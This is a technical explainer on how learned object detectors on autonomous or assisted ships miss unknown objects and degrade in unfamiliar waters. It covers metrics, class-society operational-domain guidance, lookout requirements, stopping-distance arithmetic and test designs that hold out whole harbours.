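# Unknown objects and unfamiliar waters in learned ship perception: detection, uncertainty and class approval

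## How learned perception works at sea and how it fails on the unfamiliar

A ship that steers itself or advises its crew relies on sensors to find other vessels, buoys and other floating objects nearby. Developers increasingly use learned detectors to interpret the sensor data. A learned detector is a neural network, trained on labelled examples, that marks objects in the data and gives each a class, such as cargo ship or buoy, and a score. Most of these detectors are closed-set, meaning that they can assign only the classes in their training labels. An object outside those classes is called an unknown object, and a detector may miss it or misclassify it. Detectors can also get worse at finding ordinary ships outside the waters where their training images were taken.

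Anyone who builds such a system will probably have to satisfy a classification society, such as DNV or Bureau Veritas. These organisations write technical rules for ships, approve design plans against them, and survey ships during construction and in service (International Association of Classification Societies, *Class societies in a nutshell*, 2022).

Cameras are usually used with other sensors. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NavEYE* that radar finds vessels that transmit nothing, but sea clutter and weather degrade it and its accuracy falls with distance, while lidar, which measures range with laser pulses, gives precise positions but seldom beyond 100 to 200 metres. AIS, the automatic identification system, broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio, but the international rule in IMO's *AIS transponders* applies to ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international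 voyages, and a kayak transmits nothing. Finding small craft therefore depends largely on cameras.

### From an image to labelled boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) divides the usual object detector into a sequence of steps. A failure at any step is enough to make the detector miss an object, such as a kayak seen side-on 200 metres ahead of a small autonomous ferry.

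The network first turns the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that encode local patterns such as edges and textures. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN then lays a dense grid of template boxes, called anchors, over the maps, rates how likely each is to contain any object, and keeps the best as candidate regions, about 1,000 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet skips that selection and keeps every anchor as a candidate, 163,206 for the same image.

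For each candidate, one small network adjusts the edges of the box and another scores the classes. Beside the classes that the developer wants found there is one more, background, which stands for everything else in the picture. The textbook way of turning raw scores into probabilities is the softmax. If z_i is the raw score of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the classes are boat, buoy and cargo ship, and the kayak's box gets raw scores of 3 for boat, 2 for background, 1 for buoy and 0 for cargo ship. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. These sum to one by construction, and much of the trouble with unknown objects starts there. The list has no entry for "something, but none of these", so the probability has to land on a class that resembles the object or on background. Adding ten to all four raw scores would not change the result either: the output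 ranks the classes against one another and keeps no record of whether any of them fits well. (RetinaNet and recent versions of the popular YOLO family score each class separately between 0 and 1 instead. An unfamiliar object can then score low on everything, which in practice amounts to background.)

Next the detector discards every box whose class scores all fall below a threshold. Miller and colleagues set theirs at 0.3, so the detector keeps the kayak, which it scored 0.64 as a boat. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of choosing the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes, so unknown objects don't affect the choice.

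Several boxes usually remain around the same object. Non-maximum suppression goes through them class by class, from the highest score down, and deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. Transformer detectors based on DETR learn to output one box per object, so they don't need this step, as Yehuala, Hao and Lehtola (2026) note in *Increasing the Efficiency of DETR for Maritime High-Resolution Images*.

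### Counting hits and misses

Whether a predicted box counts as a hit depends on its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the kayak's true box is 40 pixels wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too low, the boxes share 200 square pixels and cover 600, so the IoU is 0.33. Most tests require at least 0.5, so this detection fails, although a lookout would count it as a sighting. For a cargo ship whose box is 400 by 100 pixels, the same 5-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.90.

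Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Say a test contains five boats, and the detector returns four boxes labelled "boat", three of which are right. Precision is 3/4 = 0.75, recall is 3/5 = 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

Average precision (AP) also takes the scores into account. If the four boxes are ranked by score and the wrong one comes third, precision is 1 at recalls of 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.75 at a recall of 0.6. The area under this stepped curve is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. Suppose the test also contains two kayaks, and the detector has a kayak class, finds one of them and raises no false alarms. AP for kayaks is then 0.5, and mAP is 0.525. Removing the kayak class would make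 the detector less useful but raise its mAP to 0.55, because mAP covers only the classes on the list.

The suffix on mAP gives the overlap required. mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and mAP50–95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Combined scores need some care because they can rank a detector that misses more objects higher. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge in which teams had to find buoys and match them to a chart. The winner had a recall of 0.69 and the runner-up 0.76, but the winner came first because the overall score averaged F1 with the tightness of the boxes.

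### Three ways to lose a kayak

Miller and colleagues identified the step at which the detectors Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet lost each object they missed. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
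| Box adjustment spoiled a good candidate | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier put it down as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal deleted the good box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

These shares come from objects of known classes, photographed mostly on land, so they will not carry over to kayaks. They also differed between robots. Background errors made up 82.8% to 94.6% of the misses on images from an underground search robot, but the wrong class became the main cause when a robot looked at household objects from odd angles. A ship's builder would have to repeat the count on the ship's own images. For the kayak, the rows that matter most are the missing candidate, the background error and the wrong class.

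If no candidate box fits the kayak, later stages of the pipeline cannot recover it. Small size is usually the likely cause. The camera used for *WaterScenes* (2023), a dataset from rivers, lakes and canals in Suzhou, China, covers 100 degrees with 1,920 pixels, so a five-metre kayak 200 metres away spans about 20 pixels near the middle of the image. The benchmark shrinks its images to 640 pixels a side for training, which leaves the kayak about seven. Yehuala and colleagues warn that shrinking can make small objects blend into the background or vanish. The remedies are higher resolution, a different sensor, or a method that marks whatever is not water. Higher resolution takes longer to process. In the thermal-camera challenge that Kiefer and colleagues describe, 63.4% of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and higher resolution helped the entrants more than any other single measure.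 But the top three entries, which also combined six to eleven models each, processed at most 1.5 images per second, and the winner took about 100 seconds per image.

More often, the detector produces a good box but the classifier scores background higher than boat. If the two raw scores in the earlier example are swapped, so that background gets 3 and boat 2, the probability of boat drops to 0.24, below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to detect the kayak also lets through every wave crest and reflection that scored 0.24. Training on more kayaks is a better solution when examples are available. *WaterScenes* has 374 kayaks among its 202,807 labelled objects. With the camera alone, the YOLOv8-M detector reached an AP50 of 62.5 on kayaks and 95.8 on vessels. Adding three frames of radar raised the kayak figure to 79.5.

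That gain probably overstates how much radar helps. Another detector, YOLOX-M, already scored 76.1 on kayaks without radar and only 77.7 with it. The test set holds a tenth of the images, perhaps 40 kayaks, so a handful of them can move the score by several points. Plastic hulls also reflect radar weakly, and kayaks had the weakest average return of the seven classes. Miller and colleagues suggest a cheaper method for two-stage detectors. In every background error they examined, where the detector mistook an object for background, the candidate stage had marked the region as a likely object. The system could therefore issue a warning when a region rates highly at that stage but produces no detection.

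Lowering the score threshold does not help when a detector confidently gives an object the wrong name, because the score is already above it. Montoya and colleagues tested detectors on unknown objects that resembled the trained classes to varying degrees. The detectors located similar objects more easily than dissimilar ones, but also mistook them for a known class more often. The images showed animals, furniture and the like, so the results only hint that a detector at sea would tend to label a kayak as a boat and draw no box around a half-sunken log. Methods that re-score finished boxes to pick out unknown objects cannot help when there is no box, and detectors trained on road scenes produced no boxes for up to 59% of the images in one standard set of unfamiliar objects.

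Not every wrong label is dangerous. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) labels all 381,378 vessels in its dataset simply "ship", partly on the ground that the exact type is not critical for avoiding a collision. A kayak labelled as a boat is still something to steer around, but labelling it a buoy is more dangerous because a planner may expect a buoy to stay still. Stationary objects can also be mistaken for vessels. In *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels*, Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025) worked with an autonomous ferry prototype and found that an off-the-shelf detector consistently mistook a floating dock for a boat, with confidence scores up to 80%. Extra training on thousands of ship images from the internet did not help. A final round of training on the team's own 181 images, with the dock deliberately left unlabelled, largely fixed the problem, though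 the researchers concede that this could be called over-training. The detector may have learned to recognise that particular dock without learning much about docks in general.

### New objects and new waters

A kayak is a new object to a detector that has no class for it, even in the harbour where the training images came from. A cargo ship off an unfamiliar coast is a familiar object in new waters. Adding more classes will not fix the problem with the cargo ship, and adding pictures of cargo ships from the new coast will not fix the problem with the kayak, though people tend to describe both as a detector failing to generalise.

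Most published scores come from test images taken in the same place as the training images, so evidence on new waters is easy to overlook. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) reports a detector for a single marina, trained with 220 labelled images. Its AP50 stayed between 93.9% and 95.3% across five ways of splitting the data, but the paper leaves performance in other marinas to future work. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) reports a detector that scored a mAP50 of 0.951 on the ship dataset used to fine-tune it but 0.455 on 1,000 ship images from elsewhere. A general-purpose detector scored about the same on those 1,000 images, though it had learned boats only as one of the 80 everyday classes in COCO and had no further training on ship images. Differences in labelling between the two datasets may explain some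 of the drop, but hardly all of it.

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. It comes in several kinds, which call for different tests.

A shift in appearance changes how objects look but not the objects themselves or their classes. Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues (2022) observe in *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* that the water surface seems uniform but differs drastically between bodies of water. Light and weather have a similar effect. In *WaterScenes*, the camera-only YOLOv8-M had an mAP50 of 84.4 overall, 79.5 in bad weather and 74.8 in bad light, even though the dataset includes plenty of both.

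A detector's overall detection rate can change with the mix of objects it meets, even if it handles each class exactly as well as before. For example, a detector that finds 95% of ships and 60% of kayaks would find about 95% of all objects on a river where 1% are kayaks and the rest are ships. On a summer canal where 30% are kayaks, it would find 84.5%. The mix in a dataset depends partly on where it was collected. *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025) describes a dataset collected entirely in the Yangtze basin, and acknowledges that the region limits the types of vessel in it.

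A shift in the set of classes occurs when a detector meets objects that are not in its label list. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *Visual perception for long-distance and small target detection in autonomous maritime navigation*, collected images from ships' bridges and sorted them into twelve classes, including cargo ship, work boat, island, lighthouse and bridge. They write that small boats and floating debris matter for safety, but their list has no class for kayaks, swimmers or debris. The LaRS benchmark, used in the 2026 workshop, has classes for row boats, swimmers and paddle boards, and one called "other". A paddle board is therefore an unknown object to a detector trained on Zhang and Ji's classes but not to one trained on those in LaRS.

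No list of object classes can cover everything a vessel may meet. In *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*, Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015) gave a piece of floating wood and a scuba diver as examples of obstacles for a small unmanned boat. They concluded that detectors for particular classes did not suit the task, and separated water from everything else instead.

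## Stating where the ship will sail and what it must not miss

Judging whether a detector is good enough requires knowing where the ship will sail, how fast it will go and what it is likely to meet there, so a builder's first task is to write these things down. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025, guidance note NI692) defines the parts of such a statement and fills them in for an example ship.

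### Concept of operations, envelope and design domain

NI692 calls the whole statement the operational context and divides it into three parts. The concept of operations (ConOps) describes at a high level what the system is for, which tasks it performs, where the owner intends to use it and how someone might foreseeably misuse it. The operational envelope describes the system's states, from normal running to emergency, and the limits that weather, geography and equipment impose. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions that must hold for safe operation and gives instructions for keeping the system inside its envelope and handling emergencies.

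The example system navigates a ship and avoids collisions while a person supervises. Its concept of operations (ConOps) gives international waters as the intended domain. Foreseeable misuses include using it on inland waters, in ice, heavy fog or storms, or without supervision. The envelope excludes polar regions and zero visibility but allows night sailing, busy routes and port areas. The operational design domain (ODD) requires visibility above 2 nautical miles (3.7 km), no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles, at least 90% data coverage from the sensors and a live connection to shore.

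| State | When it applies | What the example prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Conditions are inside the ODD and nothing has failed | The operator monitors the system and approves or overrides its route suggestions |
| Degraded | One sensor is offline, or heavy rain hampers the cameras, but the ship remains inside the envelope | Notify the operators, switch to a simpler model, slow down |
| Fallback | Several sensors fail, or a storm affects both radar and lidar, and the ship has left the envelope | Hand over to manual control and disable autonomous actions |
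| Contingency | Hardware breaks down and the fallback measures have not brought the ship to a minimum risk condition, the safest state it can reach | Sound alarms, shut the system down, alert the remote operations centre |

The envelope is wider than the ODD. Fog by definition cuts visibility below 1 kilometre, so a ship in fog has left the example's ODD, but it may still be within the envelope, which includes fog short of zero visibility. By NI692's definitions, the ship is then in the degraded state and should slow down, which it can do only if something on board detects the change.

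A builder could not use the example unchanged. Its ConOps states that the system has a limited ability to interpret complex port traffic, yet its envelope includes port areas. The only moving objects it names are "vessels" and "obstacles". Its foreseeable malfunctions include misclassification, late detection, and missing or late input data, but not a complete failure to detect an object, which is the most worrying failure for unknown objects.

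Local detail makes a ConOps more useful. DNV wrote ConOps for the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), a trial of a risk-assessment tool for autonomous ships. One concept is a fleet of uncrewed 8-metre passenger ferries crossing 1.3 kilometres of sheltered water between central Oslo and the island of Hovedøya at 5 knots. According to the description, kayakers, stand-up paddleboarders and swimmers use the area, and most waves over two years were around 0.1 metres high. Another is an uncrewed 80-metre container ship that sails at 10 knots between Horten and Moss, across the outer Oslofjord, where waves have reached about 3.5 metres.

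A tester already knows from the ferry's description to collect images of swimmers and paddlers off Hovedøya in summer. The description also shows a weakness in the supervision. The supervisor ashore watches many ferries and steps in only when an alarm sounds. If the detector misses a swimmer, there may be no alarm, and the supervisor would have no reason to look.

### The objects on the list

*Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements* (Jokela and Kauvo, 2023), written for VTT, a Finnish research centre, starts from what human lookouts are already required to detect. Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, a lookout must detect ships and aircraft in distress, shipwrecked persons, wrecks, debris and other hazards to navigation. The collision regulations require the lookout to use hearing as well as sight.

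Kjeldstad, Kufoalor and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the existing watchkeeping regulations as a baseline for developing functional requirements*, compared Norway's watchkeeping rules with a DNV guideline, a British code of practice and research that drew partly on interviews with seafarers. The rules covered every lookout task they found in those sources. The tasks they compiled include detecting icebergs, life-saving equipment, a person overboard and "objects which cannot be identified", so noticing unknown objects is already part of a human lookout's job.

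The rules give much less help with how well a machine must perform its tasks. Kjeldstad and colleagues note that the rules do not always specify how well the crew must perform a task, but one item they took from the guidelines calls for recognizing all known unsafe operating conditions without a miss. No detector can be guaranteed to do that, so the builder has to choose a target detection rate for each type of object and justify it.

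The general duty also has to be turned into a list of specific objects for the route. A camera-based detector can easily miss the objects below, for different reasons.

| Object | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Kayak | A low, narrow hull that radar and AIS often miss |
| Paddleboard | Almost no visible hull, and an outline that changes when the rider kneels, lies down or falls in |
| Swimmer or person overboard | Often only a head above water, which waves hide part of the time |
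| Diver | Out of sight until surfacing, so a flag or marker buoy may be the only warning |
| Drifting container or log | Floats low, carries no light and rarely appears in training images |
| Fishing net | The net lies under water and only small floats show |
| Tow | Tug and barge can look like two separate vessels with open water between them, but a line joins them |
| Unusual craft, such as a raft or a floating sauna | Its shape fits no class, so a planner may wrongly predict how it will move |

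The entries for nets, tows and diver's flags should include the water that the ship must keep clear of, as well as the visible objects. Even if a detector marked a tug and its barge perfectly, a planner could still steer between them.

Each entry also needs to state its conditions, such as sun glare. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Whether at Work or at Play Remember it's a Shared Waterway* (2017) describes a passenger ferry that ran into a group of kayakers at about 20 knots, seriously injuring two people. The ferry was heading west in the late afternoon, with the sun about 15 degrees above the horizon, and the glare hid the kayaks from its operator. The final report, as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Report on New York Kayak Collision*, found the captain at fault for not keeping a safe speed or a lookout once there was glare, and also blamed the kayak company.

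Low sun can also blind a camera, but the example ODD in NI692 does not list it. The same alert notes that paddlers out after dark need only have a flashlight ready, so a builder who allows night sailing cannot assume that small craft will show a steady light. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* urges owners of small craft to fit radar reflectors or AIS transponders, which suggests that many have neither, so the builder cannot rely on these devices to make small craft easier to detect.

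### How often such objects matter

Accident records give a rough idea of what a ship must not miss. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Recreational Boating Statistics 2024* counts 3,887 incidents and 556 deaths. Vessels struck floating objects 113 times, in incidents that killed 9 people, and struck people 226 times, in incidents that killed 30. In 185 of the 226 strikes on people, the strike followed an earlier event, typically someone falling or being thrown into the water. Many of these victims were probably hit by their own boat and were never ahead of it for a lookout to see.

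The rise in the floating-object count from 54 in 2023 may mean little, because the Coast Guard changed its categories in 2024 and dropped the separate heading for submerged objects, which had 189 collisions in 2023. Non-fatal accidents are also badly under-reported. The Coast Guard cites a study suggesting that its records miss more than 90% of injuries that did not lead to a hospital stay. Kayaks and paddleboards account for 118 of the deaths from all causes, but the figures do not show how many of those followed a collision.

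The number of people at risk also matters. A US safety study found that the number of canoeists, kayakers and paddleboarders grew by nearly 22% between 2008 and 2014 (reported in MarineLink, 2017).

Lost containers are a much rarer hazard. The World Shipping Council's *Estimate of Containers Lost at Sea* (2026) puts the losses for 2025 at 1,478 out of about 280 million carried, up from 576 the year before. Even if all of them had stayed afloat all year, there would have been only one for every 244,000 square kilometres of ocean, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. But they are not spread evenly. A single incident accounted for 640 of them, and a ship passing through that area soon afterwards would have faced a much higher risk. Some stay within reach, and salvors and others recovered 128 in 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Number of Containers Lost Overboard Rises for a Second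 Year, Reports WSC*.

Neither set of figures has a category for nets, barges under tow or divers. A builder can use such data to decide which objects to test first, but a low count is a poor reason to leave a person in the water off the list. A warning to shipping about lost containers could justify temporarily closing part of the route.

### What a narrow envelope leaves out

In VTT's requirements, Jokela and Kauvo turn the lookout duty into numbers for a system of ordinary daylight cameras on merchant ships. The system has to work on the open sea, in winds up to Beaufort 3 (5.5 metres per second) and in light above 400 lux, about the level at sunrise or sunset. It has to detect that something other than water is there, but does not have to identify it.

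The system must find each object of interest 80% of the time. VTT took that figure from an IMO radar standard, under which a target should show up in eight scans out of ten. In video at 25 frames per second, misses of an unfamiliar object are unlikely to be independent, because the same network processes nearly the same picture each time. If the detector classifies a log as a wave in one frame, it may well do so in the next. The chance of missing such an object in ten consecutive frames is therefore probably higher than the one in ten million (0.2 to the power of ten) that independent misses would give.

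The required distances range from 11 nautical miles for large ships to 3.4 for a boat 10 metres long and 2 metres high. An optional requirement covers a channel marker 1 metre high at 2 nautical miles. The requirements set no distance for a person, a kayak or debris, though all three fall under the lookout duty that the report quotes.

The camera requirement is hard to reconcile with the distances, even for the listed objects. VTT asks for at least 70 pixels per degree. At that minimum resolution, the 10-metre boat would be about six pixels long and little more than one pixel high at 3.4 nautical miles. A zoom lens would help, but only over a small part of the 120 degrees the system must watch.

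VTT tested cameras from a pilot station on the Finnish coast, using only clear-weather images. A detector trained on vessels found a ferry of 50,629 gross tonnage 19 kilometres away, with a score of 0.38, and another large ferry at 20 kilometres, with a score of 0.67. Jokela and Kauvo conclude that current technology can meet the lookout requirements inside the envelope, but these two sightings are not enough to support that. Both were slightly short of the 20.4 kilometres required for ships of that size, and the published examples do not establish the 80% rate. Testing a detector trained on vessels also cannot show that a system would notice anything that is not water.

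Jokela and Kauvo acknowledge that the envelope is narrow and describe it as a first step. From Beaufort 4 upwards, the ship's motion makes the cameras harder to stabilise. They suggest starting with an aid to the officer on watch, perhaps on a cruise ship with a wide bridge. If the system replaced a human lookout, it would be outside the envelope much of the time. In late December the sun is up for less than six hours a day in Helsinki, so a ship there would be outside the envelope for about 18 hours out of 24, whatever the weather. Both of DNV's Oslofjord routes fail the open-sea condition at any hour. The light requirement sets only a minimum. Glare is covered under self-diagnosis, which requires the system to be able to warn the officer that reflections have saturated the image.

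Some developers doubt that automated systems should be measured against a human lookout. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, whose earlier proposal VTT used as its starting point, told MarineLink that people and automation differ so much that requiring equal performance becomes meaningless, at least function by function. ABB develops such systems and has an interest in how they are judged. He may still be right about individual functions, since a camera never tires and an officer can recognise almost anything, so they will fail in different situations. That would change how the system as a whole is measured, but swimmers would still belong on the list of things it must not miss. An agreed international standard is some way off. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a new output to develop a recommendation on performance standards* (2026) is a draft request that IMO begin work on one for AI in navigational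 and communication equipment.

### Pixels, seconds and stopping distance

Whether a ship can avoid an object on the list depends on how far away the camera can resolve it and how much room the ship needs. The first is simple geometry. A camera with a viewing angle θ covers a width of 2 × d × tan(θ/2) at distance d, so a 60-degree view covers 346 metres at a distance of 300 metres. If the image is 3,840 pixels wide, each metre at that distance spans about 11 pixels. A five-metre kayak spans about 55 pixels seen side-on and about seven seen end-on. A swimmer's head, 0.25 metres across, spans about three.

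At 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, a ship covers those 300 metres in about 49 seconds, but three pixels are unlikely to be enough for a detection. The narrowest box in VTT's published examples was seven pixels wide and contained a large ferry on a clear day. A head is seven pixels wide at about 119 metres, which the ship covers in 19 seconds. If the detector first shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, as the *WaterScenes* benchmark does, the distance falls to about 20 metres and the time to three seconds.

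The room a ship needs is its stopping distance, or the distance it travels forward while turning away. A builder should take both from the ship's own trials, but rough figures are enough to show the difference between vessels. For the ferry, assume five seconds to detect the swimmer and react, followed by steady braking at 0.2 metres per second squared. The distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. At 5 knots this gives 13 metres for the delay and 16.5 for the braking, or about 30 metres in all. For the cargo ship, IMO's manoeuvrability standards of 2002 offer a ceiling. They allow a ship up to 15 lengths to stop from full speed, and up to 4.5 lengths of forward travel before it has turned through 90 degrees. They apply to most ships only from 100 metres in length, so for these two vessels they serve only as a yardstick.

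| | Oslo ferry, 8 m | Cargo ship, 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 knots | 10 knots |
| Time to cover 300 m | 117 s | 58 s |
| Time to cover 119 m, where a head spans 7 pixels | 46 s | 23 s |
| Distance to stop | about 30 m (assumed braking) | up to 1,200 m (IMO ceiling) |
| Forward travel in a 90-degree turn | up to 36 m (IMO ceiling) | up to 360 m (IMO ceiling) |

The ferry has some margin, because a head spans about 28 pixels of the full image at 30 metres, the distance by which the ferry must act. That margin shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same delay and braking, a vessel at 20 knots, the speed of the ferry in the New York collision, would need about 316 metres.

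The formula can also set a speed limit for the ODD. If the detector reliably finds swimmers at 119 metres, a vessel that brakes like this one can travel at 11.6 knots and still stop in time. If dusk or choppy water cuts that distance to 60 metres, the limit drops to 7.8 knots. The builder therefore needs test results for each condition in which the ship will sail, since a detection distance measured at noon would set the limit too high for the evening.

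The cargo ship probably stops in much less than 1,200 metres, given its modest speed and steerable thrusters. If it did need that distance, a lens that showed a head seven pixels wide in time would have a view of only about 6.5 degrees, and covering 120 degrees would take 19 such cameras. Steering clear is more realistic. At 360 metres the view could be about 21 degrees wide and six cameras would be enough, as long as the ship has open water to turn into. Where it doesn't, as may happen near beaches and in narrow channels, the builder would have to lower the speed limit or exclude those waters from the ODD.

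## Testing a detector in waters it was not trained on

A speed limit derived from detection distance, like the ferry's 11.6 knots, holds only where the detector finds swimmers at 119 metres. If a builder measures that distance in only one harbour, the limit may not hold in others. To find out how the detector performs elsewhere, the builder needs to test it in waters where none of the training data was recorded.

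### Why random frames mislead

Developers commonly record video, extract frames and split them at random, perhaps 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for the final test. With video from a ship, this split puts near-copies of the training images into the test.

Liang and colleagues recorded the WUTDet images from one vessel, the 35-metre supply ship Furui 688, over three months in the waters around Zhoushan in eastern China. They kept one frame every one to five seconds, removed frames that looked too similar, and split the remaining 100,576 images 80/10/10. They balanced the three parts for object size and scene type but do not mention keeping each voyage within one part, so frames from the same voyage may appear in both the training and test sets.

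If the frames were split at random, the frames just before and after each test frame would each have an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that neither is in it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of test frames would have a training image taken five seconds earlier or later. At 10 knots a ship covers at most 26 metres in that time, so a vessel one kilometre ahead grows by less than 3% between frames. Removing near-identical frames lengthens some of these gaps, but the same vessels, shoreline and weather stay in view. A detector can then score well partly by memorising a particular ferry in front of a particular breakwater.

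### What happened on Ship-GEN

Liang and colleagues also tested on Ship-GEN, a second set of 3,276 images that combines part of WUTDet's test set, part of the *WaterScenes* test set, and the whole test set of WSODD, which covers ports, nearshore areas and open water. They kept only the ships and labelled them all "ship". They trained eight detectors on each of the three datasets separately and tested every trained version on Ship-GEN. The table gives AP50–95 for four of the eight.

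| Detector | WUTDet test, trained on WUTDet | Ship-GEN, trained on WUTDet | Ship-GEN, trained on WSODD | Ship-GEN, trained on *WaterScenes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM-D-FINE-S | 71.8 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.4 |
| YOLOX-S | 67.6 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| RT-DETR-R50VD-M | 65.9 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 28.8 |
| Mamba YOLO-M | 63.5 | 37.9 | 24.8 | 23.5 |

The best detector lost 25.5 points. Its loss in unfamiliar waters was probably larger, because some Ship-GEN images come from Zhoushan. If a third of them did, and the detector scored 71.8 on those, it would have averaged roughly 34 on the rest, though AP doesn't average exactly like this. Differences in how the three teams drew their boxes may also account for part of the drop.

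The ranking of the detectors also changed. YOLOX-S beat RT-DETR by 1.7 points on the WUTDet test but lost to it by 3.0 on Ship-GEN. A builder who chose between them by their WUTDet scores would have picked the one that generalizes less well.

Liang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on WUTDet generalise better than those trained on the other two datasets. The overall scores support this, but WUTDet has 80,461 training images and WSODD has only 7,467 images in total, so quantity may explain much of the gap. WUTDet's lead also came from small and medium ships. On large ships, those more than 96 by 96 pixels in area, all eight detectors did better after training on WSODD than after training on WUTDet. On small ships, DEIM-D-FINE-S scored 44.6 after training on WUTDet and 5.4 after training on WSODD.

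DEIM-D-FINE-S fell from 88.4 to 49.6 on large ships, normally the easiest, but only from 56.7 to 44.6 on small ones. WUTDet has the highest share of small ships of the three datasets, so many of the small ships in Ship-GEN may come from WUTDet's own test images. That would raise the small-ship score, because the detector was trained on WUTDet. Scoring each of the three sources separately would show whether this happened. A builder who copies this test design should score them separately and leave the training waters out of the new-waters score.

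### Holding out places, voyages and cameras

Builders can keep near-copies of training frames out of the test set by assigning whole recordings to one set or the other before extracting any frames. Which recordings to hold out depends on what the builder wants to claim. The Oslo ferry only crosses to Hovedøya, so its builder can train on that crossing and should hold out whole days, ideally including a season that the training data lacks. A company that wants to sell the same system in Bergen and Gothenburg has to hold out whole harbours, and one that wants to fit it to a taller ship has to hold out all recordings from one camera mounting.

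With recordings from six harbours, the builder can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each harbour has been used once for testing. The average of the six scores is a fair estimate of performance in a similar seventh harbour, and their spread shows how far off that estimate could be. If five harbours score between 60 and 65 and the sixth scores 35, the builder should first find out what is different about the sixth.

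Camera height matters because it changes what appears behind a small object. If a kayaker is 200 metres away with their head 0.9 metres above the water, the line of sight from a ferry camera 3 metres up passes over their head and meets the water about 286 metres from the ferry. In a channel narrower than that, the kayaker's head and shoulders appear against the far bank. From a ship's bridge 20 metres up, the same line meets the water after 209 metres, so the kayaker appears against open water. A detector trained on images from the bridge has therefore had few examples of kayaks in front of trees and jetties.

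The validation images should also come from outside the test harbour. If the builder adjusts the score threshold on images from that harbour, the result describes a detector already tuned to it. Individual vessels can appear in both the training and the test images. If a ferry calls at both harbours, for example, the detector may be tested on a ship it saw in training. AIS identities can help the builder find such cases and report them separately.

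Public datasets are of limited use for testing a detector in unfamiliar waters. *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) compares 25 of them and rates each by the geographic spread of its images. Ten come from a single area, such as one lake or the surroundings of one city. Six come from two to four locations, and nine from more than four, though one of those nine, GLSD, includes simulated and painted images. The Harbor Surveillance dataset covers one harbour, with ten camera viewpoints and 73 days of recording, so a tester could hold out viewpoints or days but not a second harbour.

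### Labelling the conditions

A score from a held-out harbour does little to explain why the detector did badly there. Finding the reason requires labels for the conditions in each image. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the detection of sea urchins, starfish and similar animals on the seabed. It labels every image by its appearance (visibility, brightness, colour), the composition of the scene (how crowded it is, how large the objects are, how complex the background is) and the position of the camera, then reports scores for each condition beside the overall score.

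Most of the labels come from measurements, so two people who label the same image get the same answer. In a preliminary version of the study, Wille and colleagues count an image as dark if its median brightness is below 100 and bright if it is above 130, on a scale from 0 to 255. They checked such limits against 100 images they had labelled by hand.

The seabed images also show how the effects of different conditions can be confused. The detectors did best on images with a blue cast, although these were scarce in training. But 60.1% of the blue images had high visibility, against 9.8% of all images, so clear water is a likelier cause than colour. Likewise, if every dusk recording at sea came from one harbour, nobody could tell whether the dusk or the harbour had lowered the score. The builder should therefore record each kind of light in at least two places.

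For a ship's camera, the labels might look like this.

| What to label | Details to record | Where to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Named place, open sea or channel, wave height, strength of reflections | Position log, weather station, a look at the image |
| Light and weather | Height of the sun, its angle to the camera, rain, visibility | Clock, position and heading, weather log |
| Traffic | Number of vessels in view, share of small craft, what lies behind them | Object labels, AIS |
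| Camera | Height above the waterline, tilt, field of view | Installation records |
| Each object | Class, distance, width in pixels | Object labels, radar or GPS |

A tester can use the time, position and heading to calculate where the sun stood in each image. The tester can then pick out every image with the sun low and ahead, as in the New York kayak collision, without having to judge what counts as glare.

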